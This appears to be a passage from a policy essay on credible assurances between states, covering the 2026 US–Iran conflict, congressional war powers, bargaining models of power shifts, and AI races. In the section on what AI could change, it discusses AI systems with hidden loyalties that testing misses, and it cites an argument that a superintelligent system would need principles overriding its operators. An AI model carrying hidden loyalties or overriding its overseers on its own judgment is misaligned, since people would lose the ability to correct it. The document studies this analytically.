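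The opposing view is that the United States made its later promises less credible by attacking during negotiations. "Every time we've negotiated with them, they've betrayed the process mid-negotiation," Araghchi said on December 6, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). He has an obvious interest in blaming Washington, but both wars did interrupt talks, which gives his claim some support.

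Iran's behavior also fits this view. In 2013 it accepted limits on enrichment in exchange for access to $7 billion of its frozen money, with the main sanctions still in place. In late 2026 it wanted an end to the blockade, the release of its money and a halt to the fighting before nuclear talks began. A government that expects the other side to cheat will want the other side to deliver first. But Iran could also have asked for more because closing the strait had given it more leverage.

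Iran made agreements despite its distrust of the United States. In April 2015 Khamenei warned his officials that once the Americans had what they wanted, "they will laugh at you", but Iran signed an agreement three months later. In 2026 it signed the memorandum less than four months after the United States and Israel had killed Khamenei.

Both views can be right. Two wars may have raised both the chance of attack that Iran expected if it refused (*t*) and the chance it expected if it complied (*a*). If both rose by the same amount, force would give Iran more reason to comply only if Iran also came to expect a more destructive war.

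Force has so far worked better for short-term bargains than for a lasting one. It may have helped bring about a ceasefire and a memorandum, but after two wars there was still no final nuclear agreement. The memorandum collapsed within two weeks, but this is weaker evidence that American assurances failed, because Iran's attacks on ships may have caused the collapse.

Qatar has since proposed a deal in stages, which would require less trust at the start. According to Xinhua's December summary of American news reports, the United States would lift the blockade and release some Iranian money, and Iran would let international inspectors into the bombed nuclear sites. Iran would then reopen the strait under an arrangement with Oman that Washington opposes, and nuclear talks would follow. If the United States cheated, Iran could close the strait again. But it could not take back what the inspectors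 had learned about the surviving uranium, and that information could help the United States or Israel plan another strike if it reached them.

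## Whether democratic checks make restraint believable, and what AI does to them

When Iran asked in 2021 for a guarantee that no future American president would leave a revived nuclear agreement, a US official answered that no real democracy could give one. Many political scientists have argued nearly the opposite, that democracies make unusually reliable promises because a democratic leader can't easily break them alone. If so, a very strong democracy could make its restraint believable in a way that a very strong dictatorship could not.

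Charles Lipson argues in *Reliable Partners* (2003) that democracies' promises are easier to believe because their constitutions make agreements slow to reach and undo, foreigners can follow the debate before deciding whom to trust, and voters can punish a leader who breaks his word. Lisa Martin adds in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that a legislature that helps shape an agreement is less likely to obstruct it later. According to Kenneth Schultz's *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001), opposition parties have good reason to attack a threat they think voters will not support, so when they back the government instead, a foreign state can conclude that the threat is serious.

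War also requires many people to cooperate. Officers have to obey, officials have to plan, and Congress has to fund it. Any of them can refuse, resign or talk to a reporter.

Schultz's argument about threats applies poorly to assurances. To make an assurance more believable, an opposition party would have to support leniency toward an adversary, but it often gains more by attacking the government as weak. Open debate also lets a target see a democracy's hostility as well as its good faith. Iraq saw the 1998 law calling for Saddam Hussein's removal, and Iran saw the letter from 47 senators.

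The need for legislative consent also restrains a president more in making promises than in breaking them. The American Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not specify who may end one. President Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop him. George W. Bush also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. The 2015 agreement with Iran was not a treaty, so Trump could leave it on his own authority.

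### Do democracies coerce better?

In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) reexamined the statistical evidence that threats from democracies work better. They found few successful democratic threats in the datasets behind this claim. In Sechser's collection of compellent threats, democracies did no better than other states.

This also bears indirectly on assurances, because democracies should succeed more often at coercion if they have a large advantage in making either threats or promises believable. But the United States made many of the democratic threats, and its power and ambitious demands could have hidden such an advantage.

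Targets may not see much difference between democracies and other states. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* reports a survey of 1,404 Americans about a threat against their own country. Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for going back on a public commitment. Respondents recognized that a foreign leader would suffer this damage for backing down, but they did not expect it to be greater in a democracy. Autocrats can also face audience costs if a party or a group of generals can remove them.

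Potter and Baum partly defend the older view. Using data on 35 years of military disputes, they found that voters learn of a leader's failures only where there are both widely available media and a strong opposition. In democracies that lack either, leaders can back down from threats with little punishment from voters. If the same is true of assurances, secrecy should weaken them a lot, because voters cannot punish a breach they never hear about.

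### Whether voters punish a broken promise of restraint

Kydd and McManus's model of assurances relies on audience costs. Levy, McKoy and colleagues looked for such costs in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, using a sample of 2,226 Americans recruited online in the summer of 2014. The sample was younger, more male and better educated than Americans overall. Respondents read that one foreign country had invaded another, and that the president had either promised to stay out or threatened to send troops if the attack continued. The attack continued, and he either sent troops or did not. Some respondents also read that a president who changed course had received new information and that military experts agreed with him.

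| President's first statement | What he then did | Approval | Approval if he cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will stay out | Stayed out | 51% | |
| Will send troops | Did not send them | 29% | 65% |
| Will send troops | Sent them | 53% | |
| Will stay out | Sent them | 41% | 51% |

A president who broke a promise to stay out lost 12 points with the public, compared with one who sent troops after threatening to. A president who abandoned a threat lost 22 points. Public opinion therefore did more to back up the president's threats than his promises of restraint, but a state whose threats are already believable needs more help with its promises.

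New information reduced the penalty for the broken promise to a statistically insignificant 2 points. A president who wants to break a promise can usually point to something that has changed, and if it is classified, voters have to take his word for it. In 2011, the president could have cited the danger to Benghazi if anyone had asked about the 2003 bargain with Libya.

The experiment may also understate the penalty. The attacker had done nothing to earn American restraint, whereas a target that has given up its weapons has kept its side of a deal. Levy and colleagues suspect that some respondents took "stay out" to mean only "for now". But the survey left out how the intervention ended. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain from it, and a quick victory would presumably look like a gain.

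*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a replication run in the summer of 2021, again found a penalty for abandoning a threat but none for breaking a promise to stay out. The political scientist Kai Quek had found a penalty for breaking that promise in a similar experiment, published in 2017. The results may depend on the year or on the wars people have in mind. Because the penalty appears in only some surveys, a foreign government would be unwise to stake its survival on it.

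Partisanship could also weaken democratic checks, but the evidence is mildly encouraging. *Is There a Trump Effect?* describes an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition in which Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for making threats and backing down. The experiment did not test promises of restraint.

Elections cause a different problem because they replace the person who made the promise. Lipson would reply that an autocrat can change his mind overnight, while an elected successor inherits laws and officials that slow him down. That is a fair point about ordinary agreements, but an election can bring in someone who never wanted the promise, at a time when breaking it has become easy.

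### American war powers

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Article II makes the president commander in chief. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. The president must withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress approves. That deadline can be extended by up to 30 days if the forces need the time to leave safely.

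Presidents of both parties have found ways around these rules. In 2011 the bombing of Libya passed the 60-day limit without a vote. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities", since American forces were mostly supporting their allies, had no ground troops and faced little danger. In 2018 the Justice Department defended air strikes on Syria by arguing that they were too limited to count as war in the constitutional sense. In 2025 the Trump administration held that it did not need approval to bomb Iran, and justified the strikes partly as defending another country. Patell and Guest point out that a government could defend an AI-enabled attack on a rival in the same way.

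The war that began on February 28, 2026, tested these limits more severely. The 60 days ran out around the start of May. On June 23, on its tenth attempt to stop the war, the Senate voted 50–48 for a resolution that the House had already passed, according to ABC13 Houston's *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026). It was the first concurrent resolution to pass both chambers under the 1973 law (*In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution*, 2026). Concurrent resolutions do not go to the president, so Trump could not veto this one the way he vetoed a 2019 measure on the war in Yemen.

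For the same reason, the Iran resolution probably did not bind Trump. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot change anyone's legal duties without presenting a bill to the president. ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported that the White House said the resolution had "no significance". Within about a week, the United States retaliated against Iran for attacks on two ships.

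In July the House narrowly passed another resolution, but the Senate rejected a similar one, according to Newsday's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). The Senate voted again on September 24, and the measure failed 49–50. Four Republicans supported it, one Democrat opposed it and another was absent. *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026) notes that the absent Democrat's vote would not have been enough, because Vice President Vance could have broken the tie, as he did to defeat a resolution on Venezuela.

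To force a president to stop a war, Congress would have to pass a law over his veto, so he can keep fighting with the support of only 34 senators. Judges have mostly stayed out of such disputes. In 2011 a federal court dismissed a lawsuit that ten members of the House had brought over Libya. Congress's strongest check may be its control of funding, and by June 2026 the administration needed more money for a war it had started on its own. But this check works slowly. Withholding money might shorten a war, while a target deciding whether to disarm wants to know that no attack will come.

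Iran could see from the votes that half the Senate wanted to end the war, and it could reasonably hope that American pressure would weaken. In the earlier arithmetic, this lowers the chance of punishment whether or not Iran complies (both *t* and *a*). It gives Iran a reason to wait but no particular reason to make a concession.

### Operations that Congress may not hear about

Separate rules apply to covert action, meaning attempts to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. The president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees before an operation starts but does not need their approval.

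Patell and Guest describe three exceptions. In "extraordinary circumstances", the president can limit notice to the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two committees, eight people in all. He can also skip advance notice if he later informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay, though Congress and the White House have disagreed about what counts as timely. And after 180 days he can keep restricting the information to the eight leaders by stating that the extraordinary circumstances persist, so most members of Congress might never find out.

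Military cyber operations mostly fall outside these rules. Since 2018, American law has treated secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity. The Pentagon reports the sensitive ones to the armed services committees within 48 hours, which can be after they have ended.

A government can hide advanced weapons almost as well. The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive technology in Special Access Programs, and the secretary of defense can limit information about some of these programs to a few senior lawmakers and their staff. Patell and Guest think novel AI-derived weapons might well end up there. A legislature cannot debate the use of a weapon that nearly all its members have never heard of, so legislative debate cannot reassure foreign governments about how it will be used.

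### What AI could change

Speed, secrecy and low casualties weakened these checks before AI played much of a role. American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in a single night in January 2026, and the bombing of Iran in June 2025 ended before Congress could vote. The larger effects of AI described below are forecasts.

One check on a leader is the number of people whose cooperation he needs. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this safeguard by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They worry about AI systems built to obey one leader, hidden loyalties that testing does not catch, and a small group having sole access to the most capable systems. Their subject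 is the seizure of power at home, but a leader who no longer needs his army's consent could also attack another country without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an order to break a promise has to pass through 50 people, each with an independent 5 percent chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is 92 percent, compared with 23 percent if the order passes through only five people. Real officials influence one another, so the first figure is too high, but a leader who needs fewer of them still has fewer chances of being stopped.

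If AI replaces the other 45 people, having many copies adds little safety, because copies of one model will tend to make the same decision. Together they are more like one additional person than 45. If that model also had a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would rise only to 26 percent.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a broader version of the argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work. It argues that if superintelligence could defeat foreign armies, the company, project leader or security agency that controlled it would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of its own country. A race would make this worse, since the developers would work quickly and in secret. The argument depends on superintelligence giving its owner an overwhelming military lead, which the paper assumes for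 the sake of argument. With a smaller lead, or several competing developers, Congress and the courts would keep more of their power.

AI companies further complicate assurances because a president's promise would not cover a company that controlled a dangerous system by itself. Rivals, though, may not distinguish such a company from the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go program AlphaGo, as an extension of American power. The Pentagon has also given four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company's refusal to help with an attack might restrain Washington, but a foreign government that sees the company as an arm of the state would probably discount that refusal.

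When fewer soldiers are at risk, voters also see fewer casualties. John Mueller found that public support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as American casualties mounted. Low casualties also matter legally under the Libya precedent, because Koh's argument relied on the small danger to American forces. A campaign fought by autonomous aircraft would fit that argument better than the bombing of Libya did.

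Rewriting the law would not necessarily close the gap. A 2014 bill that never passed would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest observe that an AI-enabled first strike might involve no service members and last less than a week.

### Whether AI could strengthen the checks

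AI might also help Congress oversee the executive branch. Congressional committees have small staffs, and the agencies they oversee produce far more records than anyone can read. An AI system with the right clearances could search a program's spending and messages and flag unreported operations. Military AI systems could also log every order, and those logs would be harder to deny than a conversation between two officers. These uses of AI would mostly help Congress discover a breach after the fact, and only if the executive branch shared the data.

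Systems that refuse unlawful orders could do more, because they might prevent an attack. Katzke and Futerman compare this to wanting soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and say a superintelligent system would need principles that override its operators' instructions. In the example above, a model that always refused would raise the chance of stopping the order to 100 percent, even if all the people involved obeyed. It would then be an advantage that all the copies behave alike, which is a weakness when the model is obedient.

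But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and users often find ways to get forbidden help. Someone also has to decide what counts as unlawful, and the American government's lawyers have approved strikes that many members of Congress considered illegal, such as those in the seven-month bombing of Libya. A model that deferred to those lawyers would have helped carry out the strikes.

A foreign government would also find such a safeguard hard to check. Iran could count the votes in the Senate, and it would probably have heard if a general had resigned in protest. It could not tell whether the model in an American command center would refuse an order to attack, or whether engineers had replaced that model the night before.

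## A rival whose AI lead keeps growing

A state falling behind in AI faces a harder version of the assurance problem. The leading state would have to keep its promise of restraint later, when it is stronger and has more to gain by breaking it.

Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They take the United States as the leader and point out that a penalty large enough to restrain it today might look trivial once AI had multiplied its wealth and military strength. They add that dominance might make the people in charge more ambitious. Even a small lead might keep growing if the leader used its AI to speed up its research.

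The standard account of this problem is James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). One of his examples is July 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have made itself safer by promising not to press Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, too hard in the Balkans. But Fearon argues that such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, because a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push harder, whatever it had intended in 1914.

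On this account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, whether or not it expects an invasion. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, but he thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk war.

### The arithmetic of decline

A simplified version of the models in Fearon's article and in Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows when a declining state would rather fight. Suppose that a leader and a follower both want something worth 1 in each period, now and for n later periods. It could be territory, favorable terms of trade or the freedom to run one's own affairs. If they fight, the winner keeps it for all the remaining periods. The follower's chance of winning is p1 now and only p2 later, and war costs it c whenever it happens. By fighting now, the follower can expect

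p1(1 + n) − c

If it waits, the most the leader can give it today is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period on, the leader will offer only enough to make the follower barely willing to keep the peace, which is np2 − c in total. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + np2 − c. The cost of war appears on both sides and cancels, so the follower prefers to fight now if

p1 + n(p1 − p2) > 1

When this holds, no bargain today can prevent war, because even if the leader handed over everything, it would not be enough. In the table, the follower starts with an even chance of winning (p1 = 0.5).

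| Later chance of winning (p2) | Later periods (n) | p1 + n(p1 − p2) | Can a deal today prevent war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 5 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 0.45 | 11 | 1.05 | No |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.00 | No |

A small decline can therefore be dangerous if it lasts long enough, and a large one may be tolerable if it ends soon. Patell and Guest similarly argue that a follower in AI that expects to catch up, or to gain some other advantage, needs to trust the leader's promises only until then.

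The speed of the decline also matters. Suppose the follower's chance of winning still falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but in five equal steps of 0.06. The left side of the rule is 0.5 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.8 in the first period and gets smaller after that, so the leader can keep the peace throughout. The leader would have to give the follower 0.8 of the prize at first, then 0.68, then less each period. The follower would end up with as much as it could expect from an immediate war, apart from the costs of fighting, and would get most of it early. Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side gets what it could secure by force.

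The follower also has a commitment problem. Fearon notes that if the follower could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not deteriorate and it would have no reason to fight now. But the leader knows that the follower, once it is weaker, will prefer a bad deal to a war it would probably lose.

### How much the follower would have to believe

In the case where the follower's chance drops to 0.2 for five periods, fighting now is worth 3 minus the cost of war to the follower. If the leader gives up the whole prize today and promises a share s in each later period, peace is worth 1 + 5s. A share of 0.4 brings that to 3, so a believable promise of at least 0.4 would keep the peace however small the cost of war. At 0.4, each state would get 3 in total and avoid the cost of fighting. Once its lead had grown, however, the leader could gain 1 over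 the five periods by cutting the follower's share from 0.4 to 0.2 without provoking a war.

In Fearon's model, the leader breaks its promise even though both sides understand each other's motives perfectly and neither is especially greedy. A real follower would be less sure what the leader wanted, and Patell and Guest think this uncertainty makes restraint easier to demonstrate. Suppose the leader promises the follower half the prize in later periods, and the follower thinks the leader will either keep this promise or cut the follower's share to a fifth. If war costs very little, the follower will keep the peace as long as it thinks the leader is at least two-thirds likely to keep its word.

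Changes of government make restraint harder to promise. If the follower fully trusted the leading state's current government but saw a 10 percent chance in each period that a successor would permanently drop the promise, it could still expect an average share of about 0.42. With a 15 percent chance, the average falls to about 0.39, which is slightly too little.

### Retaliation as an assurance

The rule so far assumes that war costs the follower the same now as later. If war now would cost more, the follower will attack only if it expects a steeper decline. For example, if war now would cost it 1.5 more than war later, the left side has to exceed 2.5, so the case that came to 2.0 no longer leads to war.

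A high enough cost rules out war. Fighting is worth 3 − c to the follower, while waiting gets it the 1 that the leader hands over today, even if it gets nothing afterward. The follower therefore will not attack if war would cost it more than 2. In Powell's version, war destroys part of the prize, and the declining state keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. If both states care about the distant future nearly as much as the present, a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize attracts the declining state only if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half of the prize, no decline is large enough to make war attractive.

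Nuclear weapons make war more dangerous for the follower, but they also protect it if it waits. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the larger and stronger side usually wins. He likens a crisis between two nuclear powers to an auction in which each bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe, so the side that cares more can hold out against a stronger one. North Korea has about 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy, but Fearon thinks its weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

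In the model, the follower's ability to retaliate keeps p2 close to p1. AI can make the leader richer and its army better without making the leader much more able to take what the follower values most. A follower that can destroy several of the leader's cities after a first strike has little need to trust the leader's promises, at least about the follower's own survival. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise attributes the Cold War peace to guaranteed retaliation.

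Nuclear weapons protect lesser interests less well. Fearon expects that AI could help a state seize marginal territory from a nuclear power, depending on how much each side cared about it. A follower might feel safe from invasion but still worry about islands, trading terms or access to advanced chips. On those matters, it would have to decide whether to believe the leader's promises of restraint.

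### Could AI remove that protection?

Katzke and Futerman set out two conditions for AI to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to grow very quickly, since rivals could keep pace with gradual gains. AI would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. Other writers doubt that AI would meet both conditions.

The leader could escape retaliation by destroying the follower's weapons first or by building a nearly perfect defense against them. Fearon thinks neither is likely. To disarm a well-prepared rival, the leader would have to find its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles and destroy them all at about the same time. The plan would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, and the rival could add decoys cheaply. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining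 the necessary sensor data may be impossible for any computer.

A strike that was very likely to destroy any given weapon might still leave some intact. If, to use invented numbers, it had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 300 weapons, the chance of destroying all of them would be only about 5 percent, and on average three would survive. At 99.9 percent each, the chance of destroying them all would rise to 74 percent. But the weapons might not fail independently, since an attack that disabled the command system could stop many of them at once.

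Fearon answers that governments can isolate these systems from outside networks and send orders with codes printed on paper. The effects of an attack on communications would also be temporary, so the leading state would have to follow it by bombing the victim or overthrowing its government. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy analysis, Delaney similarly expects that even against an early superintelligence, the victim would keep perhaps dozens of usable warheads.

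The follower could also try to evade missile defenses by using missiles that change course unpredictably, or by delivering bombs without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might even smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities.

Patell and Guest doubt that an AI leader would gain a decisive advantage, and cite work by Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Mitre and colleagues, and Coates in support. To gain one, the leader would need a series of technical successes that reduced the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level. They report that Coates, whose paper was still forthcoming in February 2026, considers such an advantage unlikely. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also argues that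 the military advantages of reaching AGI first are easy to overstate, partly because opponents adapt.

The skeptics have the stronger technical argument, since the leader would need near-certainty and the follower needs only a few surviving weapons. But some of their solutions would take years to build, and a few are alarming. Fearon acknowledges that the arms racing needed to restore a threatened deterrent could be dangerous. In the same collection as Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller argues that stability also depends on what leaders believe about the technology, rightly or wrongly, and Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought its deterrent was about to fail.

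### How far behind China is

By late 2026, American companies had the strongest public AI models. The best models with freely downloadable weights were Chinese and trailed them by some months. The leading laboratories also had stronger unreleased models, so public products were an imperfect guide to the gap.

A country's lead in AI capability can grow even if its lead in months stays the same. Suppose China trails the United States by six months. If capability on some measure doubles every year, American systems are about 1.4 times as capable as Chinese ones. If progress speeds up so that capability doubles every three months, they are four times as capable. The gap in capability matters more for the follower's security than the lag in months. Delaney stresses that the size of the gap is what counts, and that there is no threshold at which reaching superintelligence a week earlier would make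 the United States supreme.

China's smaller supply of computing power favors a wider gap, and Delaney thinks it might keep China behind even with the same models as the United States. But slow progress would give China time to copy American advances, and China might steal model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system. Fearon adds that good ideas for weapons still require funding, manufacturing and military training, so a lead in AI may only slowly become a lead in military power.

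Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps in different fields. That would resemble the five-step decline in the model, where bargaining could keep up. Monteiro and Debs (2018) observe in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause preventive war have been extremely rare. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary growth but less so about AI, because people who fear a decisive advantage expect AI to break with past patterns of growth.

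Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before human-level AI in which each side misjudges the other, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it encourages companies and governments to cut corners. The model gives a different reason for caution about speed, since a quick enough shift in power would leave no deal to make even if each side knew exactly where the other stood.

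### How Chinese leaders may read American intentions

Mazarr says most reports on official Chinese opinion find no sense of an approaching strategic disaster. According to these reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. They also expect open models, though less powerful, to win China influence around the world. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. These are outsiders' accounts, and they may miss what officials say in private.

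If the accounts are right, China may feel little need for American assurances yet because it doubts that a large lead is possible, not because it trusts the United States. A surprising breakthrough could quickly end this calm. Delaney warns that China's skepticism could also leave it unprepared.

Katzke and Futerman describe Chinese strategists' established concept of "asymmetric strategic stability", which relies on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. An American project that could end this vulnerability would therefore threaten something Beijing already considers essential.

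Some American statements would make such a project easy to imagine. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. The month before, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which he hoped might lead to an "eternal 1991". Americans associate 1991 with the peaceful end of the Cold War, but the Soviet Union also ceased to exist that year.

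Neither statement was government policy, and Katzke and Futerman say the usual American aim is a general technological advantage, not a race to superintelligence. But a rival that is behind would have trouble telling from outside where the pursuit of a general advantage stops.

### Would a follower go to war?

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give the United States a decisive advantage, its rivals would have a rational motive to attack first. They think the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, the project stayed secret, or the rivals thought they could win the race themselves. A rival might hope to limit the fighting by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centers and chip factories.

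The follower would be attacking while the leader's nuclear deterrent still worked. Suppose it thought an attack had a 50 percent chance of stopping the leader and a 10 percent chance of provoking nuclear retaliation, which would do damage worth 100 on the model's scale. The expected damage would be 10. If the follower stood to lose the whole prize for five later periods, it would attack only if the expected damage were below 2, so it would hold back. If it stood to lose the whole prize for fifty periods, that threshold would rise to 24.5, and it would attack. A follower that believed AI dominance would be permanent could therefore attack despite a considerable risk of nuclear war. But if the attack had only a 10 percent chance of success, the fifty-period threshold would fall to 4.1, and the follower would hold back.

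Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect that, he sees a 60 percent chance that it would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months. Together, these estimates imply a 42 percent chance of serious interference. That interference could consist of cyberattacks or deniable sabotage, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of war.

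He expects interference partly because of the history of American regime change. He also finds it hard to imagine any advance promise that would still bind the United States once ordinary international pressure no longer worked. But he notes that a state able to defeat China might not think war worthwhile, because it would interrupt trade, divert resources from rapid economic growth and perhaps put American cities at risk. China might also hold back because it feared escalation, expected to catch up, or never saw a clear moment to act. His estimates, which are personal judgments, treat a follower's fear separately from its willingness to act on that fear.

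*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, also finds a significant risk of war before one state develops it. Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and conclude instead that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. In a later article, which RAND summarizes, Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues consider six ways AI could contribute to a war, including preventive attack, and argue in the title that it "probably won't" cause one.

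This lower estimate seems more plausible for open war between nuclear powers. A follower would have to be convinced that AI could overcome its deterrent, that the change would last, and that an attack would stop it with bearable losses. If it doubted any of these, waiting would look better. These doubts are a weaker argument against cyberattacks, which bring smaller losses and which states already carry out against one another.

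Burdette and Demelash also find that states would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent one. In the first case, the likely attacker is the leader. Suppose its chance of winning a war is 0.8 and would fall to 0.5 for five periods if the follower caught up. By the same rule, its score is 0.8 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.3, higher than the 2.0 that led the follower to attack. If its lead also protected it from retaliation, it would suffer less in a war. To reassure the follower, the leader would then have to promise both not to exploit its lead and not to attack if the follower was about to catch up.

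## Demands that a rival stop developing advanced AI

A state that fears falling behind in AI could demand that its rival stop developing it, rather than attack the rival. A state that is already ahead could make the same demand to keep its lead. Either way, a rival that complied would give up something that could help it resist the next demand. Finland faced this problem in 1939 over the Karelian Isthmus, but AI could strengthen a country in many more kinds of dispute than a strip of land could.

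### Giving up a source of power

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) models this problem with two states that repeatedly divide a territory. In each period, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or starts a war for the whole territory. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much land it held in the previous period, so a state that gives up land now would be less likely to win a war in the next period.

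Fearon found that the target will accept a small enough demand, even though every concession weakens it. It accepts because conceding brings another period of peace, which can be worth as much to it as the strength it loses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the whole territory is worth 1 in each period and that each state values every period 10 percent less than the one before. Holding everything forever is then worth 10. The target holds half the territory, its chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, and war would reduce its payoff by 1. Fighting now is therefore worth 5 − 1 = 4 to the target. If it concedes, it gets the value of its remaining land this period, but after that it can count only on what it could get by fighting later.

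| What the target gives up | Land kept this period | Value today of fighting next period | Total | Compared with fighting now (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 3.51 | 4.00 | Equal |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.80 | 2.10 | Worse |
| 0.01, which also cuts its chance of winning to 0.3 | 0.49 | 1.80 | 2.29 | Worse |

The target would go to war over a single demand for 0.2, but it would give up the same land peacefully over twenty demands for 0.01. Fearon calls this "salami tactics", a term he borrows from Schelling. Each concession leaves the target a little weaker and still unwilling to fight over another small demand, so with these numbers the demands continue until it has nothing left.

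The demands would stop sooner if land mattered less in war. If losing land reduced the target's chance of winning by only half as much, the demands would shrink, and the target's holding would level off at about 0.3. If land mattered more than in the example, the target would still lose everything or nearly everything.

The table's last row describes a small concession that would take away much of the target's ability to resist. Fearon's example is land across a river, which could give whoever takes it a sudden military advantage. The target would rather fight than give up the land, although both states would be better off if the coercer could promise not to exploit its new position. If the coercer does not want the land enough to fight for it, the target keeps it.

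AI could resemble any of these cases. If AI speeds up AI research, a small loss now could grow into a large one, and each concession would make the next demand harder to refuse. But if a nuclear power can deter an invasion with or without advanced AI, as Fearon argued in 2025, it could concede a lot and still refuse to go further. The form of the demand matters too. A government might accept a limit on the size of new models that tightened slightly each year, but refuse to close all its advanced laboratories at once.

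The effect of a demand to stop also depends on which side it targets. In the previous section's model, the leader's promises were hard to believe because power was shifting toward it. Halting the leader's program would slow that shift, while halting the follower's would speed it up. A demand on the leader could therefore ease the commitment problem, but the leader probably has less to fear from refusing than the follower does.

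### Three kinds of halt

Suppose a leader demands that a follower six months behind it stop development for two years, and that capability doubles with each year of development. The table shows the leader's capability as a multiple of what the follower can build for itself.

| Deal | At the start | After two years, if the leader keeps its word | After two years, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
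| Only the follower halts | 1.4 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Both halt | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| The follower halts in return for access to the leader's AI | 1.4 | 5.7, with access | 5.7, without access |

If only the follower halts, it has to believe that a leader almost six times as capable will ask for nothing more. Inspectors could check the follower's data centers but not the leader's future intentions. Even without a second demand, the follower would lose relative power every month it complied. If the leader then used its advantage, the follower could restart its program, but it would be two and a half years behind. The Soviet Union had a similar worry about Baruch's proposal of 1946.

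In a halt by both sides, the follower has to believe that the leader has stopped, but it can partly check this. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage suggests making companies and governments account for how they use their computing power. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, and few suppliers make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could try to keep unexplained computing power, or "dark compute", to an acceptable level. Brundage thinks this is feasible for the most advanced systems but not for the many smaller ones. If inspectors caught the leader cheating after three months, its lead would have grown only from 1.4 to 1.7, and the follower could resume work.

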